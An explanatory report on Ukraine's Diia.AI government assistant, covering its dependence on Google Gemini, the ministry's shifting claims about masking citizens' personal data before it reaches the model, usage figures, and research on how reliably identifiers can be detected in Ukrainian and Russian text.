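# Personal data and dependence on Google Gemini in Ukraine's Diia.AI agent

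## What is Diia.AI and what changed in May 2026?

Diia.AI is the Ukrainian government's AI assistant for public services. People write to it in ordinary language, and it answers questions about services and provides a few of them within the chat. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation launched the assistant on the Diia web portal in September 2025 and in the Diia mobile app on 14 May 2026. The assistant relies on Gemini, Google's family of language models, which it accesses through Google's cloud. The ministry says that citizens' personal data does not reach Gemini. The ministry is also building a national model, Siaivo, with the mobile operator Kyivstar.

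The May launch was mainly a change of scale. In October 2025 Dmytro Ovcharenko, technical director of the ministry's AI centre, said the portal had an audience of 6 million people a year and the app more than 22 million, according to the ministry's summary of his interview, *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025). He called the move to the app the biggest challenge because of the load, the connections to state databases and, most of all, security.

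### How Diia gets its data

Diia (Ukrainian for "action") is an app and web portal where Ukrainians keep digital documents and order government services. It had 24 million users by May 2026, according to razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026). About 1.7 million people open it each day, according to *Де захована "база даних Дії" та як насправді влаштована держава в смартфоні*, a 1 September 2026 column on Diia's design by Vitalii Balashov, the deputy minister for cybersecurity and cloud services, for the news outlet РБК-Україна (RBC-Ukraine).

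Diia shows information from state registers, the official databases of vehicles, births, businesses and so on. When someone logs in and opens a document, Diia sends a query to the relevant register through Trembita, a state data exchange modelled on Estonia's X-Road. The query is encrypted and carries the user's electronic signature. The register returns the data and Diia displays it. When the session ends, the access token and the record of what the user looked up disappear. According to Balashov, Trembita connects nearly 200 registers and handles more than 32 million exchanges a day.

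This is what the ministry means when it says that Diia stores no personal data. Balashov compares the app to a cash machine, which shows a customer's balance for a moment and keeps no copy. He means that Diia has no central database that a thief could copy in one go. Oksana Ferchuk, who had become minister by August 2026, made the same argument about the state's whole digital system in *Створюємо технологічне майбутнє під час війни*, a November 2026 review of the ministry's work. The registers do hold the data, and Ferchuk adds that the state keeps backup copies in clouds abroad. Diia also handles the data during a session. The ministry's claim is therefore about storage and doesn't cover which other systems the data passes through.

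The comparison to a cash machine also fits a chat poorly. When the ministry added voice to the portal assistant in July 2026, it told users in *Just say your request* (2026) that the portal saves the entire text history of their conversations so they can return to it. This history shows what a person asked the state about and can include any personal details they typed. The ministry did not say in that announcement where it keeps the histories or for how long.

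### Models, agents and where they run

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from very large amounts of text. Given some text, it produces text that plausibly follows. With further training, it can answer questions, translate or work out what a vaguely worded request is about. On its own, it can only produce text, so it cannot access a register or issue a certificate.

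An agent is a language model plus software that lets the model's output trigger actions. If a user writes "I need a residency certificate", the software in a typical agent passes the message to the model, the model returns the name of the matching service, and conventional code runs that service. Roman Kyslyi, the ministry's chief AI officer, writes in *Епоха AI-агентів*, an August 2026 column for РБК-Україна, that a classic chatbot follows a rigid script, while an agent can take context into account, make decisions and carry out tasks.

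Diia.AI fits that description better for some services than for others. On the portal, it handles the whole process of getting an income certificate. The user types a request, the agent fills in the data, and the document arrives by email and in the user's portal account, according to the ministry's *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026). The software company Kitsoft, which built the portal version, specifies in *Diia.AI Now Supports Voice Conversations* that Diia generates the document. For traffic fines in the app, the assistant posts a notice with a payment link in the chat, but the citizen still has to make the payment.

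Gemini is a closed model, which means that Google keeps the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model) and customers send it text over the network and receive text back. Diia.AI does this through Vertex AI, Google Cloud's platform for organisations. The ministry does not have to buy and run specialised hardware, but every request to the model has to leave the ministry's servers, and the service works only as long as Google provides it. A self-hosted model runs on servers that its user controls, so the text can stay in-house and the developer cannot switch the model off remotely. However, the user has to buy the hardware and find a good enough model that they are allowed to run themselves.

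Diia.AI started out on cloud resources that Google had granted, according to Компьютерное Обозрение's *Google допомагає Мінцифрі інтегрувати штучний інтелект у державні сервіси* (2026), a report on a meeting between Google and the ministry in May 2026. The ministry was negotiating with Google for more capacity and special support terms. It was also testing a hybrid setup that would run part of the load on its own servers and the rest in outside clouds.

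### From the portal to the app

Mykhailo Fedorov, then the minister of digital transformation, announced the assistant in May 2025 and planned a test version on the portal for June, as the ministry reported in *Diia will have an AI assistant for services* (2025). After a delay, his team presented Diia.AI to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy on 1 September, as the president's office reported in *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects* (2025). The portal version opened to the public later that month. It could advise on more than 200 services but complete only one, the income certificate.

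The assistant launched in the app with three services: residence certificates for adults, the same certificates for children, and traffic fines, according to the ministry's 14 May release, *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026). The list did not include the income certificate, so the two versions offer different services even though they share a name and a supplier.

Besides the ministry, the project involves Google, which supplies the model and the cloud. Two foreign aid programmes supported the development of both versions. One is UK DIGIT ("Digitalization for Growth, Integrity and Transparency"), which the British government funds and the Eurasia Foundation implements. The other is EGAP, a Swiss-Ukrainian programme that the East Europe Foundation runs with Swiss support.

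In *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development*, published on 9 October 2025, the ministry said that the portal's assistant used Gemini 2.0 Flash on Vertex AI. The government site Digital State UA repeated this in *World's first national AI assistant*. The ministry's May 2026 release mentioned Gemini and Vertex AI but gave no version number, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether the app uses 2.0 Flash or a successor. Versions of a model can differ a good deal in how well they handle Ukrainian and how easily a user can manipulate them, so a test of one version is only limited evidence about another.

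The main addition since May is voice, which the ministry switched on in the portal on 15 July 2026 using speech technology from ElevenLabs. Users must enable it in the settings, and it can do everything the written chat can: explain services, look up sole proprietorship or insurance records, and order an income certificate. According to Kitsoft, the portal assistant can also look up real estate, land plots and pension records. The app did not get voice at the same time. In October the ministry was aiming to add it at the end of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ukraine's Diia AI Agent Reached 3 Million Citizens in Its First Month* (2026).

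Other announcements from the summer are still plans. In an interview that Valerii Voloshyn relayed in *Понад 5 млн українців у Дія.AI* (2026), Kyslyi described a standing instruction under which the assistant would pay any fine up to 500 hryvnias as soon as it appeared. This would give the assistant considerably more autonomy than sending a payment link does. Ferchuk wants Diia to suggest benefits and programmes based on what registers already record about a person, such as student status. She expected the first such service by the end of 2026, according to InternetUA's *"Дія" почне сама пропонувати потрібні державні послуги для громадян* (2026).

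The app version launched as an open beta, so anyone could use it while the ministry was still testing it. Three weeks later Valeriia Koval, a deputy minister, told РБК-Україна in *Міф про вибори в "Дії" та нові сервіси на літо* that the priority was to collect feedback and that the list of services would grow gradually. The ministry did not declare the beta over when it added voice to the portal in July, so open beta remains the app's last clearly stated status. razomua.media pointed out in May that the ministry published figures on reach and speed but no error rate and no procedure for challenging the agent's mistakes.

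### How many people use it

Nearly all the published figures come from ministry officials, who have counted different things at different times. Oleksandr Borniakov, then acting minister, gave one much-repeated pair of numbers at DOU Day, a technology event, the day after the app launched, as dev.ua reported in *People just sat there and attacked us*.

| Version | Date | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
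| Portal | Autumn 2025 | Over 35,000 users; over 1,000 documents | Digital State UA |
| Portal | 5 February 2026 | Over 200,000 people | The ministry |
| Portal | 15 May 2026 | Over 350,000 documents; over 6 million requests | Borniakov, in dev.ua |
| Portal | 4 June 2026 | Over 350,000 people | Koval |
| Portal | June 2026 | 2 million messages from over 350,000 people | The ministry, in EconoTimes |
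| Portal | 16 July 2026 | 400,000 people; over 8,000 income certificates | Kyslyi, in Voloshyn |
| App | First 24 hours | 100,000 people | Koval |
| App | About a week after launch | 1 million users | razomua.media |
| App | Two weeks after launch | Nearly 2 million users | Koval |
| App | First month | 3 million people | The ministry, in EconoTimes |
| App | 16 July 2026 | 5.5 million users, over 1 million of them in active dialogue | Kyslyi, in Voloshyn |
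| Not specified | 9 November 2026 | 3.7 million people in three months | Ferchuk |

The app figures are consistent with one another, but the July entry changes how to interpret the earlier ones. Of the 5.5 million users in July, only a little over 1 million had an active dialogue with the assistant. The ministry has not explained what the others did. Some may have opened the chat and left, and some may only have received an automatic notice of a fine. EconoTimes wrote that 3 million people used the agent "to generate records and pay fines" in the first month, which probably overstates how many did so. Ferchuk's 3.7 million is lower than the July total because it covers only three months.

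Diia.AI is also easy to confuse with the separate AI consultant in Diia's customer support, which predates the assistant in the app. In February, the ministry said the consultant had helped more than 1 million Ukrainians. By May, it had handled over a million requests from almost 900,000 people, according to razomua.media. These figures do not include the million users that Diia.AI gained in the app's first week or so.

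The portal figures conflict in two places, and one conflict has a likely explanation. dev.ua reported 350,000 issued documents in May, but two months later Kyslyi counted just over 8,000 income certificates, the only document the portal assistant was known to issue. A running total cannot fall, and Koval and the ministry's June update both give 350,000 as the number of people, so either Borniakov or the reporter probably gave the number of users as the number of documents. The ratios support this. There were about 3 documents for every 100 users in autumn 2025 and about 2 in July 2026, whereas the May figure would imply roughly one for every user. If the lower count is right, people have mostly used the portal assistant to ask questions and have rarely obtained documents from it.

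The other conflict, between 6 million requests and 2 million messages, can't be resolved in the same way. Both numbers come from the ministry and are only weeks apart. Borniakov said that a very large part of the requests were attempts to break the bot, so perhaps his figure includes traffic that the June update left out. "Requests" may also count each call between Diia's systems, and one message could trigger several calls. Neither official source defined its unit. The lower figure fits better with Ovcharenko's October 2025 estimate of about 300,000 requests a month. At that rate, the portal would have received around 2.4 million by the middle of May.

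## What does the ministry say happens to personal data in a request?

The ministry has said since the 2025 launch that citizens' personal data stays out of Gemini, even though Diia.AI sends Google some text whenever it uses the model. Officials have explained this in different ways, and have promised much less in some statements than in others. The explanation that fits most of their statements is that Diia replaces personal details in a message with placeholders, sends the altered text to Gemini and puts the details back into the reply. Data from state registers would not go to Gemini at all. The ministry has not publicly given enough detail to confirm this.

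### The statements side by side

Fedorov described a hybrid system in *Diia.AI*, an article for a government website in the week the portal version launched. Part of the system runs on local servers inside Diia's perimeter and part uses Google's cloud. Ukraine's contact point at the OECD gave nearly the same description in OECD's *Diia AI Assistant* (2025), an entry in an international catalogue of AI policies. Fedorov returned to the subject in Google's *A Vision for AI in Government* (2025), a conversation with two Google executives. The most detailed account is about the contractor Kitsoft's work. It appeared in December as Lviv IT Cluster's *Diia.AI* (2025) and also, without a visible date, as Digital State UA's *Diia.AI: Building the Architecture of an AI-Native State*.

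Before it announced the app, the ministry gave two more versions of what happens to personal data, in *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026) and *A global case study from Google* (2026). Borniakov then described the mechanism at DOU Day, and Kyslyi described it to Reuters (Marchandon and Lo Nostro, 2026, *Ukraine to pick AI models operated without provider control, official says*).

| Date | Speaker | Statement | What it commits the ministry to |
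|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Fedorov | Register data is "shielded from the cloud model" | Keeping register data from Gemini; nothing about what users type |
| 9 October 2025 | The ministry | User data "is not fed into the Gemini model" | Keeping all user data from Gemini, if taken literally |
| 17 October 2025 | Ukraine's entry at the OECD | Register data is "not transferred to the cloud" | Keeping register data off Google's servers altogether |
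| 30 October 2025 | Fedorov, to Google | Citizen data is "depersonalized and hidden from the model" | Altering the data first |
| 16 December 2025 | Kitsoft account, in Lviv IT Cluster | Names, addresses, document numbers and other identifiers do not go to the model | The most specific promise, though not in a ministry release |
| 20 February 2026 | The ministry | The model processes requests but "does not store user data" or train on it | Limits on storage and training only |
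| 3 March 2026 | The ministry | The AI has no access to "raw personal data" | Altering the data first; altered data may reach Gemini |
| 14 May 2026 | The ministry | Personal data does not enter the "public Gemini model" | Unclear, because it depends on what "public" means |
| 15 May 2026 | Borniakov, in dev.ua | Software "encrypts" personal data and decodes the reply | Sending personal data only in coded form |
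| 7 July 2026 | Kyslyi, in Marchandon and Lo Nostro | Ukraine strips personal data before sending queries | Removing the data first |

### Where the statements differ

Taken literally, these statements describe four different arrangements: Gemini receives no personal data, Diia removes the data first, Diia encodes it and later restores it, or the model receives the data but does not keep it.

The statements conflict partly because they cover different data. Fedorov's September statement covers only register data, so it doesn't apply to an address that a user types into the chat. The ministry's October statement covers all "user data", which would include the message itself. But Gemini can't respond to a message it never receives, so the ministry presumably meant the details that identify the user.

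The February statement is the weakest on this point because it would still be true if Diia sent Gemini every name and address that users type, provided that nobody stored the data or trained on it. Whether Google stores anything depends on its terms of service and the ministry's settings, not on masking.

The May statement is harder to interpret. "Public Gemini model" could mean the consumer chatbot that anyone can use, in which case the ministry was only denying that it sends data there. It could also mean the underlying model that all of Google's customers share. *Diia.AI on smartphones*, the aid programme EGAP's version of the same announcement, uses the phrase "general Gemini model", which points towards the second meaning. The ministry may also have been thinking of personal data being used for training. According to dev.ua, European partners and security experts most feared that Ukrainians'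 data would get inside language models and stay there forever.

The ministry was firmer in the other half of the May sentence, where it said that Diia processes personal data exclusively within its secured perimeter. Vertex AI would ordinarily count as outside that perimeter, so this should rule out sending the data to Google in any readable form. But the ministry did not define the perimeter. If it counted its own Vertex AI account as part of the perimeter, the statement would not rule that out.

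The term "the cloud" is similarly vague. In its February release, the ministry credited a move to Google's cloud with protecting government data from Russian missiles and cyberattacks, but did not say which data it had moved. The OECD entry's claim that register data does not go to the cloud is therefore best read as applying to Diia.AI's requests, not to everything the state does with its registers.

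Removing data also differs technically from encoding it, because Diia must keep a way to decode an encoded name. It can't restore a name it has deleted from the message, although it can still add the user's details from a register. According to Digital State UA, Diia removes all personal data from requests on the portal, Gemini responds to the gist of the request, and Diia adds the relevant data locally. Borniakov instead described encoding, the day after the app launched. The portal and app versions may work differently, or the two accounts may simplify the same system in different ways.

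Kyslyi told Reuters that Ukraine removes personal data because it does not control Google's models, and he called Gemini an "interim" solution. This suggests that the ministry does not want to rely on Google's promises alone. Danylo Tsvok, who previously spoke for the ministry on AI, told RBC-Ukraine in *AI with Ukrainian DNA* that running a national model on state infrastructure would guarantee that data does not leave the country. With Gemini, some data does leave. Kyslyi said that Diia.AI uses servers in the European Union.

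All of these accounts come from the ministry, its contractor or publications that used their material. They are good evidence of how the system is supposed to work, but much weaker evidence that it works that way every time.

### Why "encrypts" probably means placeholders

Borniakov cannot have meant that Diia encrypts the whole message and Gemini reads the result. A language model relies on the patterns of ordinary text, and good encryption hides those patterns from anyone without the key. "I need a residence certificate" might become "q7Zf0LmX", which Gemini could not distinguish from an encrypted question about traffic fines.

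If Google had the key, it could decrypt the message before passing it to the model. The model would then receive plain text, which Borniakov said the system avoids. Ordinary encrypted connections work this way. They protect a message on its way to the server, where the recipient decrypts it. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, but it slows computation too much to be realistic for a live chat with a model of Gemini's size. None of the official accounts mention it.

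The remaining possibility is that Diia encodes only the personal details and leaves the rest readable. "I need a certificate for Sofiia" could become "I need a certificate for q7Zf0LmX". Gemini can recognise this as a request for a certificate without knowing the name. Either an encrypted name or a label such as PERSON-1 would work as a placeholder, but a plain label is easier for a model to copy correctly into its answer.

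Two other accounts support this reading. Melnychenko's *Ukraine is creating its own AI*, which summarizes an RBC-Ukraine piece with Tsvok, reports that Diia.AI uses masking. Apolitical's *Diia.AI*, a case study for public servants, describes a four-stage process in which Diia replaces identifying information with neutral placeholders and restores it afterwards in government systems. It adds little independent confirmation, because Apolitical wrote it with AI assistance and cites the ministry and a European Commission profile for parts of it.

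If this is right, the text is pseudonymised data for Diia, not "anonymized" as the ministry said in March, because Diia can restore the details. Whether it also counts as personal data for Google is a legal question.

### The path of a request

The published accounts are detailed enough to reconstruct most of a request's path, but the order of some steps is guesswork. The accounts mainly describe the portal version.

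1. **Login and consent (documented).** The user signs in and agrees to interact with the assistant, according to Digital State UA. Diia now knows who the user is, so they should not need to type their name to identify themselves.

2. **Guardrail (documented; position inferred).** Fedorov wrote that all queries pass through a filter that blocks potentially harmful or suspicious content. Borniakov said the team had to install an additional protection system against users' attacks. Neither said where the filter runs or whether it comes before masking. This matters, because a filter in Google's cloud that checked unmasked text would defeat the purpose of masking it later.

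3. **Masking (documented; method inferred).** Diia filters the message and removes personal data before the request reaches the model. The ministry calls the barrier between user and model a gateway. The software could look for fixed patterns such as phone numbers, use a smaller language model to find names, or do both. Its error rate is a separate question.

4. **Retrieval of service descriptions (documented in outline).** Ovcharenko, in *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, the abstract of a conference talk, described a design based on retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The software searches a collection of texts and adds the relevant passages to the model's input. For Diia.AI these are presumably descriptions of government services. The search may itself use a model, and officials have not specified whether that model is also in Google's cloud.

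5. **Choice of service (documented for the portal; details inferred).** Kitsoft connected the assistant to Diia's services through the Model Context Protocol, a standard format for connecting language models to other software. The format lists the available services, the parameters each one needs and the result it should return. Gemini presumably receives the masked message with this list and returns the name of a service and any parameters. Ordinary software then makes the call.

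6. **Register query (documented; route inferred).** Diia retrieves the data from the registers in real time, inside its perimeter. It probably uses Trembita, as it does when a user opens a document in the app. The query can use the identity from the login, so Gemini does not need to supply it.

7. **Document (documented for the portal).** Diia generates the document from the register data. In the app, the user can download the residence certificate from the chat, according to Dovhaniuk, in *"Diia" launched its own AI agent in the application*.

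8. **Reply (documented; restoration method inferred).** Gemini produces a general response and Diia adds the user's personal data locally. Borniakov said that the software decodes the response before the user sees it.

The order of steps 5 to 7 protects register data. Gemini finishes its work before Diia contacts the register, and the task doesn't require Diia to send the result back to Gemini. Unlike masking, this protection doesn't depend on software recognising a name or an address, so the ministry's claim is more reliable for register data than for what people type.

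Kitsoft's platform, Liquio, made it easier to process language in the cloud and personal data on local servers. Liquio already ran the portal's services, so Kitsoft could let the assistant start them by adding a layer rather than rebuilding the government systems behind them. Fedorov calls this split a "hybrid" system. In May 2026, the ministry was testing a different hybrid setup, which would also move part of the AI load to its own servers.

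Another Ukrainian ministry chose a more closed design. Google DeepMind's *The Ministry of Economy, Ecology and Agriculture of Ukraine digitizes licensing process* describes the ministry's system, which is built on Gemma, Google's open-weight model. In it, Google says Ukrainian law requires AI in public services to run in closed infrastructure, without calling outside systems or depending on the cloud. Diia.AI calls an outside system whenever it uses Gemini, so either Google described the law too broadly or Diia.AI has some legal basis for working differently.

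### An invented request, from message to certificate

The table below shows how the system would handle a message from a mother who types more than she needs to, assuming that Diia uses placeholders. The names, labels and wording are invented.

| Stage | Text | Where it is |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | I need a residence certificate for my daughter Sofiia Marchenko, born 12 March 2017. We moved to 14 Sadova Street, Poltava, in June and her school wants it by Friday. | Diia |
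| Masked message | I need a residence certificate for my daughter PERSON-1, born DATE-1. We moved to ADDRESS-1 in June and her school wants it by Friday. | Diia, then Google |
| Gemini's output | Service: child residence certificate. Reply: I can order the certificate for PERSON-1. Please select the child below. | Google, then Diia |
| Restored reply | I can order the certificate for Sofiia Marchenko. Please select the child below. | Diia |

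To get from the third row to the fourth, Diia needs a lookup table that stays inside its perimeter:

| Placeholder | Original text |
|---|---|
| PERSON-1 | Sofiia Marchenko |
| DATE-1 | 12 March 2017 |
| ADDRESS-1 | 14 Sadova Street, Poltava |

Placeholders have an advantage over deletion when a request mentions more than one person. If the mother had mentioned two children and wanted a certificate for only one, Gemini could tell PERSON-1 from PERSON-2, but it couldn't tell two blanks apart. In Ukrainian, names change their endings according to their role in the sentence, so software that restored each name in its original form would sometimes make a grammatical mistake.

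The rest of the process does not need Gemini. Diia can show the mother a list of her children, and she ticks the right one. Dovhaniuk reported that parents can order the document for one child or all of them this way. Diia then queries the register, generates the certificate and places the file in the chat. The certificate does not have to pass through the model, even in masked form. The name in the mother's message does not have to reach the register either, because her login and tick are enough.

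She could also have typed "I need a residence certificate for my child", which contains nothing to mask. Masking is meant for people who volunteer personal details, as people often do when explaining a problem. Even when masking works, Google still receives the information that someone has a daughter at school, moved in June and needs a document by Friday. Those details alone are unlikely to identify her, but more unusual ones might.

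The Kitsoft account suggests that even less reaches the model. It gives "the user wants to open a business" as an example of what remains after filtering. This is more likely a loose description of a message with its identifiers removed than a literal example. If it were literal, Diia would have to summarise each message before sending it, leaving out the school and the move, and software that could reliably summarise any request could already do much of what Diia uses Gemini for.

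### When the answer depends on personal data

A certificate request is easy to handle because Gemini only has to identify the service. Questions about a user's own records can be harder. If a business owner asks which tax group he is in, Diia can add the answer locally, but a useful answer to whether another group would be cheaper depends on his income and type of business.

Diia can have Gemini explain the tax groups in general terms, which protects the data but makes the assistant less useful, or it can send Gemini the relevant figures without his name. Fedorov's September 2025 statement rules out the second option, because the figures would come from a register. The ministry's March 2026 statement that the AI bases its answers on anonymised information seems to allow it. The difference between the two statements will matter more if the ministry goes ahead with its plans for an assistant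 that suggests benefits based on a person's records.

Traffic fines raise a similar problem. Dovhaniuk reported that the app posts the amount, date and details of a violation in the chat, and a receipt after payment. Diia can produce these notices without Gemini, but chat software commonly resends earlier messages to the model with each new one, because the model otherwise has no record of the conversation. If Diia does this, it has to mask or leave out its own notices as well as the user's messages. The official statements do not cover this.

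They do not explain what happens to the lookup table either. Melnychenko reported that Diia.AI encrypts conversation histories with unique keys. Encryption makes sense because Diia can decrypt a stored conversation when the user returns to it. To show the full text, Diia must keep either the original messages or the masked ones with a way to restore them. Diia can do this while keeping personal data away from Gemini, but the data can remain in Diia's systems long after the assistant has replied.

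### Fine-tuned, or supplied with documents?

The ministry's accounts also conflict on how Gemini gets information about Ukrainian services. Fedorov wrote in 2025 that the model was "further fine-tuned" on Ukraine's digital infrastructure, including services from Diia and its business and education platforms, and the OECD entry has nearly the same wording. Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional examples, which changes its parameters.

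The people who worked on the assistant describe retrieval instead. Ovcharenko does, and so does *AI as a Product*, the abstract of a talk by Korovin, one of the ministry's AI product managers. It mentions "our RAG architecture" and keeping personal data out of the model. Retrieval adds the relevant text to each request without changing the model, so the ministry can update an answer by editing a service description.

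The accounts don't contradict each other, because a system can use both methods. But retrieval is more likely, since the engineer and the product manager both mention it and it suits services whose rules change often. Fedorov may have used "fine-tuned" loosely. In the same article, he wrote that the team uses feedback to fine-tune the assistant, which could just mean correcting its instructions and source texts.

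The distinction matters for privacy mainly because users who mark an answer as ineffective can explain why in a feedback form, where they may well describe their own case. At the portal launch, the ministry said that it continued to "train the model based on feedback", as reported in UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine*. If this meant actually training the model on users' messages, any personal details in them could influence its parameters. The ministry's February 2026 statement that the model does not use user data for further training suggests otherwise. Training on public service descriptions would not raise this concern.

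### What the ministry has not made clear

The ministry has set out what an organisation should do before launching an AI agent. In *Від ШІ-асистентів до ШІ-агентів* (2026), guidance on AI assistants and agents that it issued in April 2026, a month before the app launch, it recommends:

- establishing a legal basis for processing the data and recording its purpose
- preparing a privacy notice that discloses any external models and transfers to outside processors
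- filtering out unnecessary details and pseudonymising or anonymising the rest where possible
- assessing the risks, including the effects on data protection and human rights

The guidance names Diia.AI as an example of "conditional autonomy", the third of its five levels above zero, at which a system acts within set policies while a person monitors it. It also warns that giving model suppliers detailed data about users' interactions may be hard to justify under data protection principles, which is a good argument for masking. But the ministry also recommends logging all incoming requests and generated responses. If Diia.AI keeps such logs, personal details may also remain in them unless Diia masks them there too.

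A search of public sources found no privacy notice, terms of use, impact assessment or independent audit specific to Diia.AI, though some of these may exist on the Diia portal or inside the ministry. If users agree to the interaction before they start, as Digital State UA describes, some consent wording must exist. Cabinet decree No. 693 created a public legal basis for AI support on the portal, according to 112.ua's *Cabinet allowed the use of artificial intelligence in «Diia»*.

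Ovcharenko has discussed the project at greater length in an interview with the technology outlet DOU and, with Tsvok, in an October 2025 episode of the AI HOUSE podcast. The ministry does not describe masking in its summary of the DOU interview.

Outsiders can't easily fill these gaps by testing the service. A researcher can inspect the traffic between a phone and Diia, but the masked text travels between Diia's servers and Google's. As a partial test, a researcher could type an invented surname and ask the assistant for its third letter. If Diia had replaced the surname with PERSON-1, Gemini could answer correctly only by luck, so a correct answer would suggest that the name had reached Gemini. A wrong answer or a refusal would prove little, since models make spelling mistakes and the guardrail might block the question. A stronger check would compare a sample of original messages with the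 text Diia sent to Vertex AI, but only the ministry or an auditor working with it could do that.

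## How well can personal data be removed from a written or spoken request?

Software finds tax numbers and phone numbers in a message more reliably than names, and it often leaves in details such as a village or an injury. Diia's masking, which swaps personal details for placeholders before a message goes to Gemini, therefore probably catches most but not all identifiers. The ministry has not published an error rate, and no independent test of the masking is known. The best evidence comes from tests of similar software, many of which used other languages and invented data.

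### Precision and recall

Researchers judge this kind of software by two measures. Recall is the share of the personal details in a text that the software finds, so low recall leaves people's data exposed. Precision is the share of the fragments it flags that are personal, and low precision makes the answers worse by masking harmless text. Suppose a batch of messages contains 100 personal details, and the software masks 95 fragments, of which 90 are personal. Its recall is 90/100, or 90%, and its precision is 90/95, or about 95%.

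Many tests combine the two in a single score, F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In the example, F1 is 0.92. Software with the precision and recall values swapped would also score 0.92 but miss about 5 details instead of 10. F1 is useful for comparing detectors, but it doesn't measure how much data gets through.

### Numbers in fixed formats

Tax, phone and document numbers are the easiest personal details to detect because they follow known patterns. A Ukrainian tax number has ten digits, and the last is a check digit calculated from the other nine, so software can tell a plausible tax number from a random string.

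In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) tested pattern matching alone on 1,000 synthetic Russian documents. It detected about 91% of passport numbers, tax numbers and similar identifiers with no false alarms, but none of the names. Some of the documents contained numbers written out in words, split by dots or mistyped. Typos are hard to detect because a tax number with one wrong digit fails the validity check but can still identify its owner.

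Real users write numbers in even more ways. In July 2026 the European Commission specified how Google must anonymise search queries before it shares them with competing search engines. Google filtered the queries with its own commercial detector, set to look for 42 types of identifying or confidential information. *Anonymous in Name Only* (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) examined six months of filtered queries from Ireland and Spain and found that the detector had missed private phone numbers typed in groups of three digits, and hundreds of Gmail addresses that included a full name, often with "at" in place of the @ sign.

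The detector was only part of the problem. The Commission's rules also let through any word or number that at least 50 users had searched for, and most groups of three digits meet that threshold. Diia has no reason to use such a rule, but its users will also put spaces in their phone numbers. More patterns would help, but Sánchez and colleagues found that patterns loose enough to catch malformed identifiers also flag a lot of harmless text.

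### Names, typos and mixed languages

Names are harder to detect because they have no fixed format and Ukrainian inflects them, so Sofiia can become Sofii, Sofiiu or Sofiieiu. A man's surname Marchenko becomes Marchenka in some grammatical cases, while a woman's stays the same. A detector that only looks up names in a list will miss many of these forms, so modern detectors rely on language models that also use the surrounding words.

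Two studies tested such detectors on Ukrainian. *Improving Named Entity Recognition for Low-Resource Languages Using Large Language Models* (Radchenko and Drushchak, 2025) used 560 Ukrainian texts, including news, social media posts and contracts, in which people had marked names, organisations and 11 other categories. *MultiGraSCCo* (Baroud, Otto and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to translate 63 synthetic German clinical texts into nine languages, including Ukrainian, and to adapt the names and places to each country. Its test covers personal data specifically and separates direct identifiers, such as names, from indirect ones, such as family circumstances.

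Russian is a reasonable stand-in for Ukrainian because it inflects names similarly. Besides Beskorovainyi's test, *Evaluating Named Entity Recognition Models for Russian Cultural News Texts* (Levchenko, 2025) tested how well models find people's names in event announcements. *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) covered 51 types of personal data in 25 languages, including Russian and Czech but not Ukrainian.

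| Test | Text | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baroud and colleagues | Ukrainian clinical texts | Models trained on Ukrainian examples | F1 0.90–0.92 for direct identifiers, 0.72–0.77 for indirect ones |
| Baroud and colleagues | Ukrainian clinical texts | Model trained only on German examples | F1 0.79 for direct identifiers, 0.66 for indirect ones |
| Radchenko and Drushchak | Ukrainian news, posts and contracts | Best trained model | F1 0.89 |
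| Radchenko and Drushchak | Ukrainian news, posts and contracts | GPT-4o, with instructions only | F1 0.72 |
| Beskorovainyi | Short synthetic Russian texts | pii-guard, the best existing Russian tool | Recall 97.7% for numbers, 99.5% for names and addresses |
| Beskorovainyi | Long synthetic Russian documents | pii-guard | Recall 92.4% for numbers, 73.4% for names, addresses and organisations |
| Levchenko | Russian event announcements | GPT-4.1 | F1 0.94 for people's names |
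| Vats and colleagues | Synthetic records in 25 languages | Presidio, a widely used rule-based tool | F1 0.20 |
| Vats and colleagues | Synthetic records in 25 languages | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | F1 0.64 |

The scores are not directly comparable because the tests used different categories and different rules for what counts as a match. For example, pii-guard does not look for organisations, which lowers its score on the long documents. Within each study, scores varied widely with the choice of detector and its training. Training on Ukrainian examples helped a lot, so the ministry would do better to train a detector on Ukrainian requests than to use a general-purpose tool unchanged.

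The Ukrainian scores probably overstate how well personal data can be removed from a chat. Baroud and colleagues corrected the typos in their texts before translating them. In one clean-up step, Radchenko and Drushchak discarded any apparent person's name that began with a lower-case letter, which makes sense for edited text but not for messages typed on a phone. Typos and odd number formats can make removal much less reliable. pii-guard left at least one personal detail visible in 41% of Beskorovainyi's clean documents and in 89% of the noisy ones.

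Many Ukrainians also mix Ukrainian and Russian in speech known as surzhyk, so the same man might appear as Mykola in one sentence and Nikolai in the next. None of these studies tested masking on surzhyk. The closest evidence is *What are Foundation Models Cooking in the Post-Soviet World?* (2025), which studied questions about food. The models were worst at identifying where a dish came from when Ukrainian texts used its Russian and Ukrainian names about equally often. Mixed names may cause similar trouble for a detector, but the study doesn't establish that.

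People also abbreviate personal data, for example by giving a surname with an initial. In the test by Vats and colleagues, Presidio found only 2% of such partial mentions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. Large language models are much better at finding these mentions, but Diia would have to run one on its own servers. Radchenko and Drushchak trained the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 to an F1 of 0.89 on Ukrainian, about the same as their best detector.

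### How many messages might get through?

In a service this large, even a small error rate could leave identifiers in many messages. The ministry counted 2 million messages on the portal by June 2026. If 10% of them, or 200,000, contained an identifier, masking that missed 1% of these would let 2,000 messages through, and a 5% miss rate would let 10,000 through. The true share may be lower, since logged-in users don't need to type their names. If 2% of messages contained an identifier, the totals would fall to 400 and 2,000.

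The error rates are assumptions too, but they are realistic. pii-guard left some personal data visible in 0.7% of the short Russian texts, which averaged about 90 characters and are the closest match to a service request. According to *GLiNER Guard* (2026), which describes that set of texts, 79% of them contain personal data, so the rate among those is about 0.9%. The best existing tool for British English left some visible in 4% of texts, but those texts were much longer. If Diia's detector missed 10% of identifiers, which is possible given the Ukrainian F1 scores, 20,000 messages would get through with an identifier still visible.

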